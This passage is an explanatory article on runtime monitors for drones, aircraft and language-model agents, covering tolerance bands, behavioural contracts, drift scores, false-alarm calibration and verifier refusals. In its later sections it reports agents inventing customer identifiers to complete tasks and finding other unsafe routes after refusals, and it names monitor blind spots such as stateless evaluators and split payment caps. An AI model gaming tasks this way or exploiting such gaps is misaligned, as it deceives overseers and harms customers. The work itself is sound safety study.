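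In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, aircraft controlled only by neural networks collided. With the checker, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like a roundabout. The checker's simulation has to finish quickly enough to be useful and predict the aircraft's motion correctly. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider it overly burdensome to require an accurate model, since traditional control theory requires one too.

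### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching to full braking is abrupt, which passengers would dislike. Barrier functions allow a gentler response. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. They then allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. The function α, which is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, sets how quickly the machine may use up its remaining margin. When h is large, it may fall fast. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h can't fall any further and the machine stays in the safe set.

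For the drone, a natural choice is h = d − v²/10, the distance left over after braking at 5 m/s². Let u be the acceleration towards the edge and let α(h) = h, with time in seconds. Since d shrinks at rate v,

dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u ≥ −h, which gives u ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 10 m/s, the limits are as follows, leaving out reaction time and position error:

| Distance to edge | h | Highest permitted acceleration towards the edge |
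|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (braking at half strength) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (braking at full strength) |

At each moment, a small optimization program finds the permitted command u that minimizes ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the command the unverified controller requested. When the drone is 15 m away, the program leaves a request to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged, but it replaces a request to hold speed with braking at 2.5 m/s².

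The guarantee holds only if some available command satisfies the condition at every point in the safe set. In this example, full braking always does, because h includes the stopping distance. If an engineer used h = d instead, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition would not constrain the command. Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large safe set with the right properties as the key challenge of the method. In their comparison on a simple vehicle, the barrier methods were slightly more conservative than switching because they start to intervene earlier.

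The Robotarium is a laboratory where anyone can run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet. Its staff can't verify every submitted program, so a filter based on barrier functions adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

### Scoring how close a run came to a violation

Signal temporal logic extends the "always" and "eventually" operators to measured quantities. A formula in this logic has a *robustness score* as well as a verdict of true or false. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is a margin. For a basic condition such as d ≥ 1, the score is d − 1. The rest follows from a few rules:

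| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ over the period |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ over the period |

Suppose the drone must always stay at least 1 m inside the boundary and must at some point come within 2 m of its landing pad. Its distances from the boundary are 12, 6, 3 and 5 m, which exceed the minimum by 11, 5, 2 and 4 m, so the score for "always" is the smallest margin, 2 m. Its distances from the pad are 40, 20, 5 and 0.5 m, so the score for "eventually" is the largest margin, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m. The whole run gets the lower of the two scores, 1.5 m, so it would still have satisfied the rule if every measurement had been wrong by less than 1.5 m.

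A score can mislead when a rule mixes units. If one part of the rule has a margin of 2 m and another has a margin of 5 °C, the smaller number is 2, but this doesn't show which limit is closer to being broken. Someone first has to decide how many degrees count as equal to one metre.

A good score so far also doesn't mean that the machine can recover. For the rule d ≥ 0, the drone that is 8 m from the edge and moving towards it at 10 m/s has a score of 8. If the monitor simulates the braking manoeuvre and scores the predicted path instead, it gets −2, because the drone would stop 2 m past the edge. Hobbs and colleagues' test for a recoverable state amounts to the same calculation, since it checks that the smallest margin along the fallback's predicted path isn't negative.

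### The theorem and its assumptions

All these methods lead to a theorem of the same form. If certain assumptions hold, then for any unverified controller,

x(0) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S ⊆ C_A for all t ≥ 0

Slagel and colleagues proved a version for Simplex in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They use three conditions: S is the safety rule, M is the condition under which the unverified controller may stay in charge, and G describes a state that the fallback can handle. S is then always true if an engineer can show that:

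1. at the start, S is true and so is M or G;
2. from any state that satisfies S, the unverified controller can't break S before the next check, and M or G is true when that check comes;
3. from any state that satisfies G, the fallback keeps S true however long it runs.

For the drone, S means being inside the boundary, M means being more than 16 m from it, and G means having room to stop. The proof treats the network as a black box, but it needs some limit on what the network can do between two checks. Slagel and colleagues assume a maximum speed in their examples. Without one, the network could fly the drone any distance in half a second, and nobody could show that step 2 is true.

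Written out in full, the drone's guarantee depends on quite a lot:

| Assumption | For the drone | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule correctly describes the harm as a condition on the state | Stay inside the boundary | The map puts the boundary in the wrong place |
| The monitor measures every relevant quantity to within a known error | Position is accurate to 1 m | Satellite navigation is off by 5 m |
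| The state changes at a limited rate, as the model predicts | Speed never exceeds 10 m/s | The drone goes into a dive |
| Disturbances stay within known limits | The calculation allows for the wind | An unusually strong gust arrives |
| The fallback has enough power over the machine | It brakes at 5 m/s² | A rotor fails |
| Checking and reacting take a limited time | At most 0.5 s | The processor is overloaded |
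| The machine starts in a recoverable state | It takes off well inside the boundary | Someone switches it on at the edge, already moving |
| The fallback ends in a state that it can maintain | It hovers | The battery runs out |
| The monitor, switch and fallback work, and the unverified controller can't interfere with them | They run on a separate processor | The network's software crashes a shared one |
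| The fallback causes no other harm | It can brake freely | Another drone is close behind |

The hovering drone shows how easy it is to overlook an assumption. Hovering is safe for about twenty minutes, but the theorem covers all future time, so the fallback has to land the drone eventually.

Engineers can relax some assumptions by computing every state the machine might reach under any disturbance in a chosen range, rather than making one prediction, and requiring all of those states to be safe. This covers ordinary gusts and small errors in the model, but it narrows the tolerance band, and the guarantee still doesn't hold for a gust outside the range. Neither approach helps if the quantity can change by any amount in one step, as a refund total can.

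Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be enough. The extra parts cost money, can fail, and give attackers more targets.

### Twelve pilots and a nuisance limit

The best-known evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the unverified controller is the pilot. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, the system uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery. If that path, with a buffer, would hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

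In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also gives the developer's own estimate that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from pilots flying into the ground, which make up three quarters of F-16 fatalities. Neither figure shows how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily or failed to pull up in service.

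Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2% per activation. This is a very good result, but it falls far short of the standard in civil aviation, where engineers may have to show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. Tests alone can't establish a rate that low, which is one reason engineers want proofs as well.

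The designers of the collision avoidance system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions" in its requirements. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot predicted that pilots would turn the system off after a single false pull-up.

To find out when an automatic recovery becomes a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much time remained at each recovery before a pull-up would just scrape the ground. Based on these flights, they counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained. The system therefore has to act late enough not to bother pilots, but while the aircraft can still physically avoid the ground.

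Auto GCAS also does not intervene during landing or refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a system it relies on has failed. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Each exception makes the system more acceptable but removes some protection.

The F-16 record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can protect a machine whose controller nobody can verify. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because pilots rarely steer into the ground on purpose, whereas a network trained to save time might constantly fly close to its limits and so depend on the monitor far more often.

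### A standard for unmanned aircraft

ASTM International has published a standard, F3269, for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind and as a possible way to certify aircraft whose main controllers can't pass traditional checks. The first version was based on Simplex, and the second allows filters such as barrier functions.

The standard discusses aircraft with several fallbacks, such as those for avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of forbidden airspace. Each might have a sound proof, but an aircraft can be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may cross into forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. A single system that considers all the dangers together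 could find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

### Monitors around neural networks

Recent work applies the same architecture to machines that rely on neural networks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) focus on isolating the network from the monitor by running them in separate parts of one computer. The network runs on an ordinary operating system, while the monitor, the fallback, the sensors and the motors belong to the protected part. If the network crashes, is attacked or responds too late, the fallback can still take over.

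They tested the design on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright and on a small wheeled rover, and report that the fallback kept the network from causing failures in both. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the fallback can recover. The rover's surroundings were too varied to describe with equations, so its monitor uses limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. These limits are sensible, but someone has to choose them well, and they don't come with the same proof of recovery.

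A rover or a car also has to find the obstacle before it can measure the distance. Bansal and colleagues build on an obstacle detector that uses laser measurements and classical geometry instead of a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be, and this limits how fast the car can safely drive. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m high only within 20 m. A car with the drone's brakes and reaction time could then go no faster than about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

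In the earlier version of Bansal and colleagues' system, the safety layer could intervene only by stopping the car, which made the driving very cautious. Now it sends the network the limits that its proposed action would break and requests another action, much as AgentSpec can prompt a language model to reconsider. It overrides the network only if the new proposal also fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety constraints if the check never approves an unsafe action, the car starts in a region where a safe action is always available, and the safety layer stays within the conditions it was designed for. The proof covers detecting whether an obstacle is present, but not identifying its type.

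Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models to interpret sensor data. They don't want such a model to control the machine directly, but they accept that its errors will enter the monitor's description of the world. They want each component to report "unknown" when its confidence is low, so that the monitor can treat the situation as risky. This doesn't help when a model is wrong with high confidence. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the monitor has no distance to measure, even though the proof about the brakes is still correct.

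## Tolerance bands for agent behaviour

The drone's tolerance band of 16 m follows from four measurements, but an engineer has nothing comparable to measure for a refund agent. If the agent refunds order 4471 instead of 4417, the call is wrong by only two digits, but the money goes to the wrong customer. The engineer still has to decide what "slightly off plan" means. They can count something exactly, such as pounds or deleted rows, count the edits needed to turn the plan into the run, compare the agent's recent actions with a baseline of past behaviour, or allow a certain rate of minor violations.

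The table applies the first three measures to an agent whose plan is to look up the order, check eligibility, refund and email the customer. All the customers are eligible, and within each row the agent behaves the same way with every customer.

| Habit | Money paid beyond what is due, per customer | Edits from the plan | Drift from the baseline (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also queries the courier's tracking page | £0 | 1 | 0.11 |
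| Refunds first and checks eligibility afterwards | £0 | 2 | 0 |
| Refunds £180 for a £45 kettle | £135 | 0 | 0 |
| Emails the receipt to a stranger | £0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the harmless courier query raises the drift score, and emailing a receipt to a stranger leaves all three numbers at zero.

### Counts, edits and drift

An exact count is the easiest band to enforce, because the monitor only has to add and compare. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets limits of this kind on how much an agent may consume and how long it may run. Whoever bears the loss can usually set the threshold, as a shop manager knows roughly how much the shop can afford to lose in a day. But harm doesn't always grow with the count. Deleting 10,000 rows of expired vouchers may not matter, while deleting the one row with the shop's bank details would.

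The limit can also be wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a contract in which a policy service must supply valid authorization and the agent must keep its refunds within the authorized limit. If the service returned a limit of £1,800 instead of £180, the agent could refund far too much while staying within its band.

Edit distance counts the steps someone would have to add or remove to turn the run into the plan. Like the alignment scores in process mining, it gives an extra courier query the same weight as a skipped eligibility check, so whoever sets the limit, normally the plan's author, can only permit both or forbid both. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) avoids this problem by using a contract that defines a class of acceptable outcomes instead of a fixed sequence of tool calls. Any valid resolution, justified abstention or handover to a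 person satisfies the contract. Engineers can keep the operating limits in a separate, versioned file, so a manager could lower the refund cap without rewriting the rest of the contract.

Drift detection compares how often the agent uses each action with how often it did so during a period of good behaviour. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

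P contains the action frequencies in a sliding window of recent actions, Q contains the baseline frequencies, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution matches another. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two periods have no action in common. In the baseline, the refund agent uses each of four tools for a quarter of its calls. With the courier query, it uses each of five tools for a fifth of its calls, which gives a score of 0.11. The score doesn't depend on the order of the calls or the sums of money.

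Engineers have to find the alarm threshold by trial in each deployment, and the baseline can go out of date. After Christmas, many customers might ask about gifts that don't qualify for a refund. The agent would then refund less often and the drift score would rise, even if it handled every request correctly. Conversely, if the agent was already mishandling some requests when the engineers recorded the baseline, the monitor would treat those mistakes as normal.

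### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj's framework also gives a formal definition of an acceptable rate of minor violations. A contract is a tuple

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains conditions that must be true before the agent starts. The invariants I are conditions on the state, and the governance constraints G are conditions on the agent's actions. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft constraint if it recovers soon enough, and R specifies how to recover, for example by asking the model to rewrite its answer. In the shop, "never refund more than the customer paid" would be a hard constraint and "keep a polite tone" would be a soft one.

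Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent satisfies at step t. Over a session that runs to step T, the agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, given that the preconditions hold,

- the probability that C_hard(t) = 1 at every step is at least p;
- the probability that every drop of C_soft below 1 − δ ends within k steps, and before the session does, is also at least p.

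Suppose the shop has ten soft constraints and chooses p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent violates one soft constraint, C_soft is 0.9, which is inside the band. If it violates two, C_soft is 0.8 and the agent has three steps to recover.

This definition allows frequent violations. The agent could be rude in every message and never have to recover, as long as it satisfied the other nine constraints. It could also violate two constraints for three steps, recover for one and start again, spending up to three quarters of a long session outside the band. Setting p = 0.95 allows hard violations in one session in twenty, so a shop with 400 refund conversations a day could have 20 with a forbidden action and still meet the target.

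Researchers also define the symbols differently. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats p as a success rate over k consecutive observations and δ as a limit on drift. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat 1 − δ as a confidence level. Buyers of a monitor with these parameters should ask which definition the seller uses.

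### The drift bound

Bhardwaj combines two measures into a drift score D: the weighted share of constraints the agent is violating and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The default weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Bhardwaj then assumes that D changes over time according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. If drift builds up by 0.02 per turn and the correction removes it at a rate of 20% per turn, D settles around α/γ = 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Once D has settled, the probability that it exceeds α/γ by η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). With σ = 0.02, D is above 0.2 at most 0.7% of the time.

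The drone's equation comes from mechanics, which limits how fast a real drone can lose speed. No similar law requires an agent to follow the drift equation with constant α, γ and σ. The equation also produces continuous paths, whereas an agent can behave perfectly for eleven turns and empty an account on the twelfth. Even then the score might hardly change, because in a contract with twelve equally weighted constraints, violating one adds only 0.6/12 = 0.05 to D. The main condition, γ > α, guarantees only that average drift stays below 1, which is the highest value D can take.

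### Testing the contracts

In the main experiment, seven language models acted as financial advisers in 420 sessions of six turns. Half the sessions had a contract, and GPT-4o-mini judged compliance with 12 constraints on each turn. With a contract, the agents violated soft constraints an average of 6.15 times per session, compared with 0.10 times without one. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", arguing that a contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed.

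That explanation is hard to accept, because Bhardwaj later replayed the sessions that had run without contracts through the same evaluator, which should have detected any hidden violations. The contracts may have made the agents worse at following soft constraints, or the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Six violations in six turns could also mean that a single constraint failed on almost every turn.

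Average compliance with hard constraints rose from 96.1% to 97.3%, but the increase was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. Only the agents with contracts had the rules in their prompts, which might explain the gain. The monitor logged hard violations but didn't try to correct them. When Bhardwaj inserted contradictory instructions into other sessions, one model's compliance with hard constraints fell from 100% to 93.3%, which is poor for rules that are supposed to have no tolerance.

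The evidence for the drift bound is weaker still. In sessions of twelve turns, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the last one, so it had not clearly settled. Agents without contracts received no drift score, so the experiment can't show that contracts reduce drift. In another test, Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract, including the recovery mechanism. According to the equation, weaker correction should increase drift, but each of the four models had the same average drift, to three decimal places, under all five versions of the contract. This is surprising because Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent.

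The contracts are therefore more useful as a way to write down a tolerance than as evidence that an agent will stay within it.

### False alarms over a long task

Every band also stops some good work. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, a 50-action task has a 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 chance of finishing without an interruption, so the monitor interrupts about 39% of such tasks. The share depends heavily on the length of the task:

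| False alarms per action | 4 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

A shop that processes 400 four-step refunds a day would have about 16 false alarms daily, which is manageable. But an agent that needs 200 actions to repair a piece of software would rarely finish without one.

False alarms may cluster in unusual tasks, in which case the 39% figure is too high. The bounds in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which do not assume that false alarms are independent, put the share of interrupted tasks between 1% and 50%.

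The shop could require two monitors to agree before interrupting a task. If their errors were independent, this would reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%. But Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj found that two copies of the same model working in sequence both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. They tested agents rather than monitors, but if two monitors shared errors to the same degree, the rate would fall only to about 0.95%.

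Making alarms easier to recover from helps more. If each action has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and 95% of false alarms clear when the monitor asks the agent to try again, at most 50 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2.5% of 50-action tasks remain stuck. Bhardwaj uses the same calculation to show the value of recovery after real violations.

### Calibrating the threshold

These calculations assume that the monitor's true false-alarm rate is 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested calibration methods on language models that classify emails as phishing or safe, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Common methods missed the target by 1.2 percentage points on average, and one classifier based on Claude exceeded it by 3 points. Conformal calibration kept the rate within the target. If an agent monitor had a false-alarm rate of 4% per action, false alarms would interrupt 87% of 50-action tasks.

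Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the ranks of past scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a version for robots that controls false alarms over a whole run instead of a single action. A shop could use it as follows:

1. Collect 99 runs in which the agent behaved well.
2. Record the highest suspicion score that the monitor gave at any point in each run.
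3. Set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 scores.

If a new good run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, however many actions the run contains.

The guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new product range, a new version of the model or a fraudster who studies the monitor could break this assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another study of robots, acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately for tasks absent from the calibration data. Conformal calibration also does not guarantee how many bad runs the monitor catches, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target.

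*PrefixGuard* (2026) presents monitors that predict from an unfinished trace whether a language-model agent will fail, and it calibrates them to raise false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. In 25 of 48 experiments, including all 12 on WebArena, the monitor raised no alarms. Its risk scores were too coarse, and successful runs reached the highest risk level so often that no threshold within the 10% limit could single out the failures. The best result came from the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, where one monitor caught 83.7% of failures with false alarms on 8.8% of successful runs. On command-line tasks, no monitor caught more than 31.3% of failures.

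*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes related work, including CORA, which calibrates when an agent operating a graphical interface should act or abstain. These methods replace a guessed threshold with a measured one, but still need a score that separates good runs from bad ones.

### Small refunds and running totals

Suppose the shop accepts refunds within £2 of the correct amount and its agent makes 400 refunds a day. If each refund is equally likely to be £2 too high or £2 too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the daily total is typically off by about £2 × √400 = £40. If the agent always overpays by £2, every refund is still within the tolerance band, but the shop loses £800 a day, or £292,000 a year.

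A running total of the errors distinguishes an agent that errs in both directions from one that always overpays. With a daily limit of £120, three times the typical error, the monitor would rarely stop the first agent but would stop the second after 60 refunds.

If the shop caps goodwill credits at £500 per calendar day, the agent can pay out £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after. Capping the total over any 24-hour period prevents this. Two simultaneous conversations can also exceed the cap if the monitor checks a £15 credit in each against the same £480 total, so it must reserve the money before it allows a payment. When an agent passes work to other agents, their budgets must fit within its own, a rule that Bhardwaj attributes to Ye and Tan's framework.

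A contract can miss the total. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their evaluator as stateless because it can judge any turn without the turns before it. The shop would have to include the running total in the data the evaluator receives. Otherwise, the evaluator would pass each of the 400 refunds individually.

The shop also has to decide whose refunds to add together. A fraudster with twenty accounts can stay under a per-customer limit on each one. A shop-wide limit would stop the fraud but also block honest customers until the total fell.

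### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading falls between the drone and the refund agent because its quantities are exact, but physics doesn't limit how fast they change. Trading firms therefore set their own limits. A price band rejects orders too far from the current market price, a position limit caps what the firm may hold, and a kill switch blocks new orders and cancels open ones.

In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to have controls covering erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset limits on total credit and capital, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Each firm sets its own thresholds.

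On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost control of its order system. The US securities regulator traced the failure to a faulty installation of new code, which activated old code that Knight had left in its router (SEC, 2013). The router no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

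A limit on the price or size of each order may let through millions of ordinary-looking orders. The SEC said Knight should have had a control that checked orders just before they reached the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router sent nearly 19,000 orders for every customer order, so even a very loose threshold on that ratio would have caught the fault within seconds.

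Knight had a tool for monitoring its total risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that nobody had connected it to order entry. Exceeding a capital limit therefore didn't stop the router from sending orders while staff looked for the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the router and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

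When the orders stopped, Knight owned a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. A kill switch can't undo purchases already made, so it has to act while the position is still small enough for the firm to absorb.

Knight's case is good evidence for automatic cumulative limits on agents that handle money, because a refund total can jump just as a trading position can. It is less useful for agents that send emails, because there is no benchmark for detecting a misleading sentence in the way that a trading firm can check an order against the market price.

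### Rules without a band

Some violations do all their damage the first time. If the agent sends a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, apologizing within three steps doesn't make the customer safe. People can also exploit an allowance. If the shop tolerated one refund a day to an unverified account, a fraudster could claim that refund. Rules about who receives money or personal data, and about deleting records that nobody can restore, should therefore have no tolerance band.

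*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) enforces rules in this way. The agent can submit a proof that a call keeps the contract, and a gate called the Airlock decides what may execute. Its theorem states that the system complies at every instant until the contract closes, whatever calls the agent requests. The theorem has no δ or recovery window, but it assumes that the models of the tools, including their side effects, are correct.

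Zero tolerance works only if the monitor can check the rule exactly. A program can check exactly whether an email's recipient matches the address on the order, but deciding whether the email is misleading usually requires a language model. If that model wrongly flags 1% of honest emails, a zero-tolerance ban on misleading emails interrupts about 39% of tasks that involve 50 honest emails. The shop could accept those interruptions or replace the rule with one that a program can check, such as allowing only wording that staff have approved.

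## Graded responses, from correction to shutdown

When the refund agent proposes to pay £180 for a £45 kettle, a graded response gives the monitor up to eight options, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe. Each requires the monitor to know something different:

| Response | In the shop | What the monitor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the action | Pay £45 instead of £180 | The correct action |
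| Refuse with a reason | Block the refund and report that the customer paid only £45 | Which rule the call breaks |
| Ask for a new plan | Have the agent work out again how to settle the complaint | What has already happened and what remains to be done |
| Narrow permissions or slow the agent | Remove the payment tool, or allow one refund every ten minutes | Which tool or rate makes the harm possible |
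| Pause for a person | Hold the refund until a member of staff has looked at it | Who can decide, and how long the case can wait |
| Undo | Recover the £135 that the shop didn't owe | Every effect of the action and how to reverse it |
| Hand over to a fallback | Let a fixed script or a colleague finish the case | Whether the fallback can cope with the case as it stands |
| Shut down | End the run and cancel the agent's access | Whether the work can safely stop at this point |

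A monitor doesn't have to try the responses in order. If the agent is about to email the shop's customer database to a stranger, asking it for a better plan would be too mild.

### Correcting or refusing one call

Lowering the refund to £45 is the least disruptive response, because the customer gets the right amount and the model doesn't have to run again. An edit automaton is the theoretical model of a monitor that makes this kind of correction. But to correct an action, the monitor has to know the right one, not just that the proposed one is wrong. For the kettle, the order record gives the correct amount. If the agent has checked order 4471 and then proposes a refund on 4417, the record doesn't show which order the customer meant, and a monitor that guesses could pay the wrong person.

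A silent correction also misleads the agent. If the agent's record still shows a £180 refund, its next email will promise the customer £180. The harness should show the agent the amount actually paid. It should also log the correction, because staff may need to find the cause of the error, such as a customer's message instructing the agent to refund more.

The monitor needs only the rule to refuse a call and give a reason. The refusal requires at least one more model call, and it works if the agent can act on the reason. In an example from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an airline agent tried to change a passenger's flights without checking the passenger's identity. A verifier, here a language model that judges each proposed action, refused the call and named the missing check. The agent then asked for the passenger's details, confirmed them and completed the change.

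### What happens after a refusal

A refusal doesn't finish the customer's task, so Sah and colleagues judge their verifiers by the safe success rate, which they calculate as

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rewardᵢ · (1 − Violationᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs. Rewardᵢ is 1 if run i leaves the database in the correct final state and 0 otherwise, and Violationᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks any rule during the run. A run scores 0 if the monitor blocks the £180 refund and the agent never pays the £45, or if the agent pays the correct amount without verifying the customer's identity.

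Sah and colleagues compared three designs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In the simplest, every tool call executed immediately. The second added a planning step and a verifier that looked for general mistakes, and the third also gave the verifier the written policy. One language model played every role within a design. After a refusal, the agent received the reason and tried again, but after three consecutive refusals the system let the last attempt through. The researchers collected 2,970 runs, using two open-weight models and repeating each task three times.

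In the retail domain, the verifier running on GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals. Yet the safe success rate was below 5% in seven of the eight combinations of model, domain and verifier design. The designs with a verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the simplest one, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax". Some of this overhead comes from the planning step, so the verifier alone would add less.

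These results might suggest that blocking ruined the agents' chances, but the agents rarely succeeded safely without a verifier either. The table compares the simplest design with the one whose verifier had the policy:

| Model and domain | All successes | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
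| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The more important problem was that the models invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a retail customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent got full marks for the task. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. If this figure pools all three designs, as it appears to, at least 90% of the runs with a verifier contained invented identifiers.

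Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after a refusal. The audit suggests a simpler explanation for much of it: the verifier often failed to recognize invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues propose a check in code that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. They haven't tested it, but it would be easy to build for order numbers.

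After an intervention, which could be a refusal or a tool error, the agents completed between 6.0% and 26.2% of tasks, depending on the model, domain and design. They completed only 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the only trouble was one or more refusals, and 7.7% when a run contained both a refusal and a tool error. The refusals may have occurred in harder tasks, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of a refusal, but they provide little evidence that a refusal by itself greatly reduces task completion.

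More retries probably wouldn't have helped. In over 95% of the 2,414 sequences of refusals, the verifier refused once and then passed the next proposal. Only 28 runs reached three refusals in a row. The verifier returned the same reason each time in those runs, and only one of them succeeded. A shop could therefore allow one or two retries and then move to a stronger response. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists retries without an automatic cutoff as a common mistake. Letting the third attempt through was reasonable in a simulation, but a real shop that did so would pay the £180 because the agent had asked three times.

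Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study that nobody has independently replicated. The models it tested are also small. With Soteria, which shows the agent a verified way forward after a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of retail tasks without breaking a rule. The two studies used different rules and audits, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but blocked agents clearly don't always have safe success rates below 5%.

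### New plans, fewer tools and slower work

Sometimes the agent has to change more than one call. If the eligibility check on the kettle comes back "no" and the monitor blocks only the refund, the next step in the plan is still an email saying the money is on its way. The monitor can ask for a new plan, but it must pass on what has already happened, or the new plan may repeat a payment. This adds another round of planning and, if the shop requires approval, another approval. The agent might also replace one forbidden £180 refund with several smaller goodwill credits, so the limits on totals must carry over to the new plan.

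Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework written by staff at the bank Barclays, turn this into one of four levels of containment:

1. The agent keeps working, but the monitor records more and asks a person about high-risk decisions.
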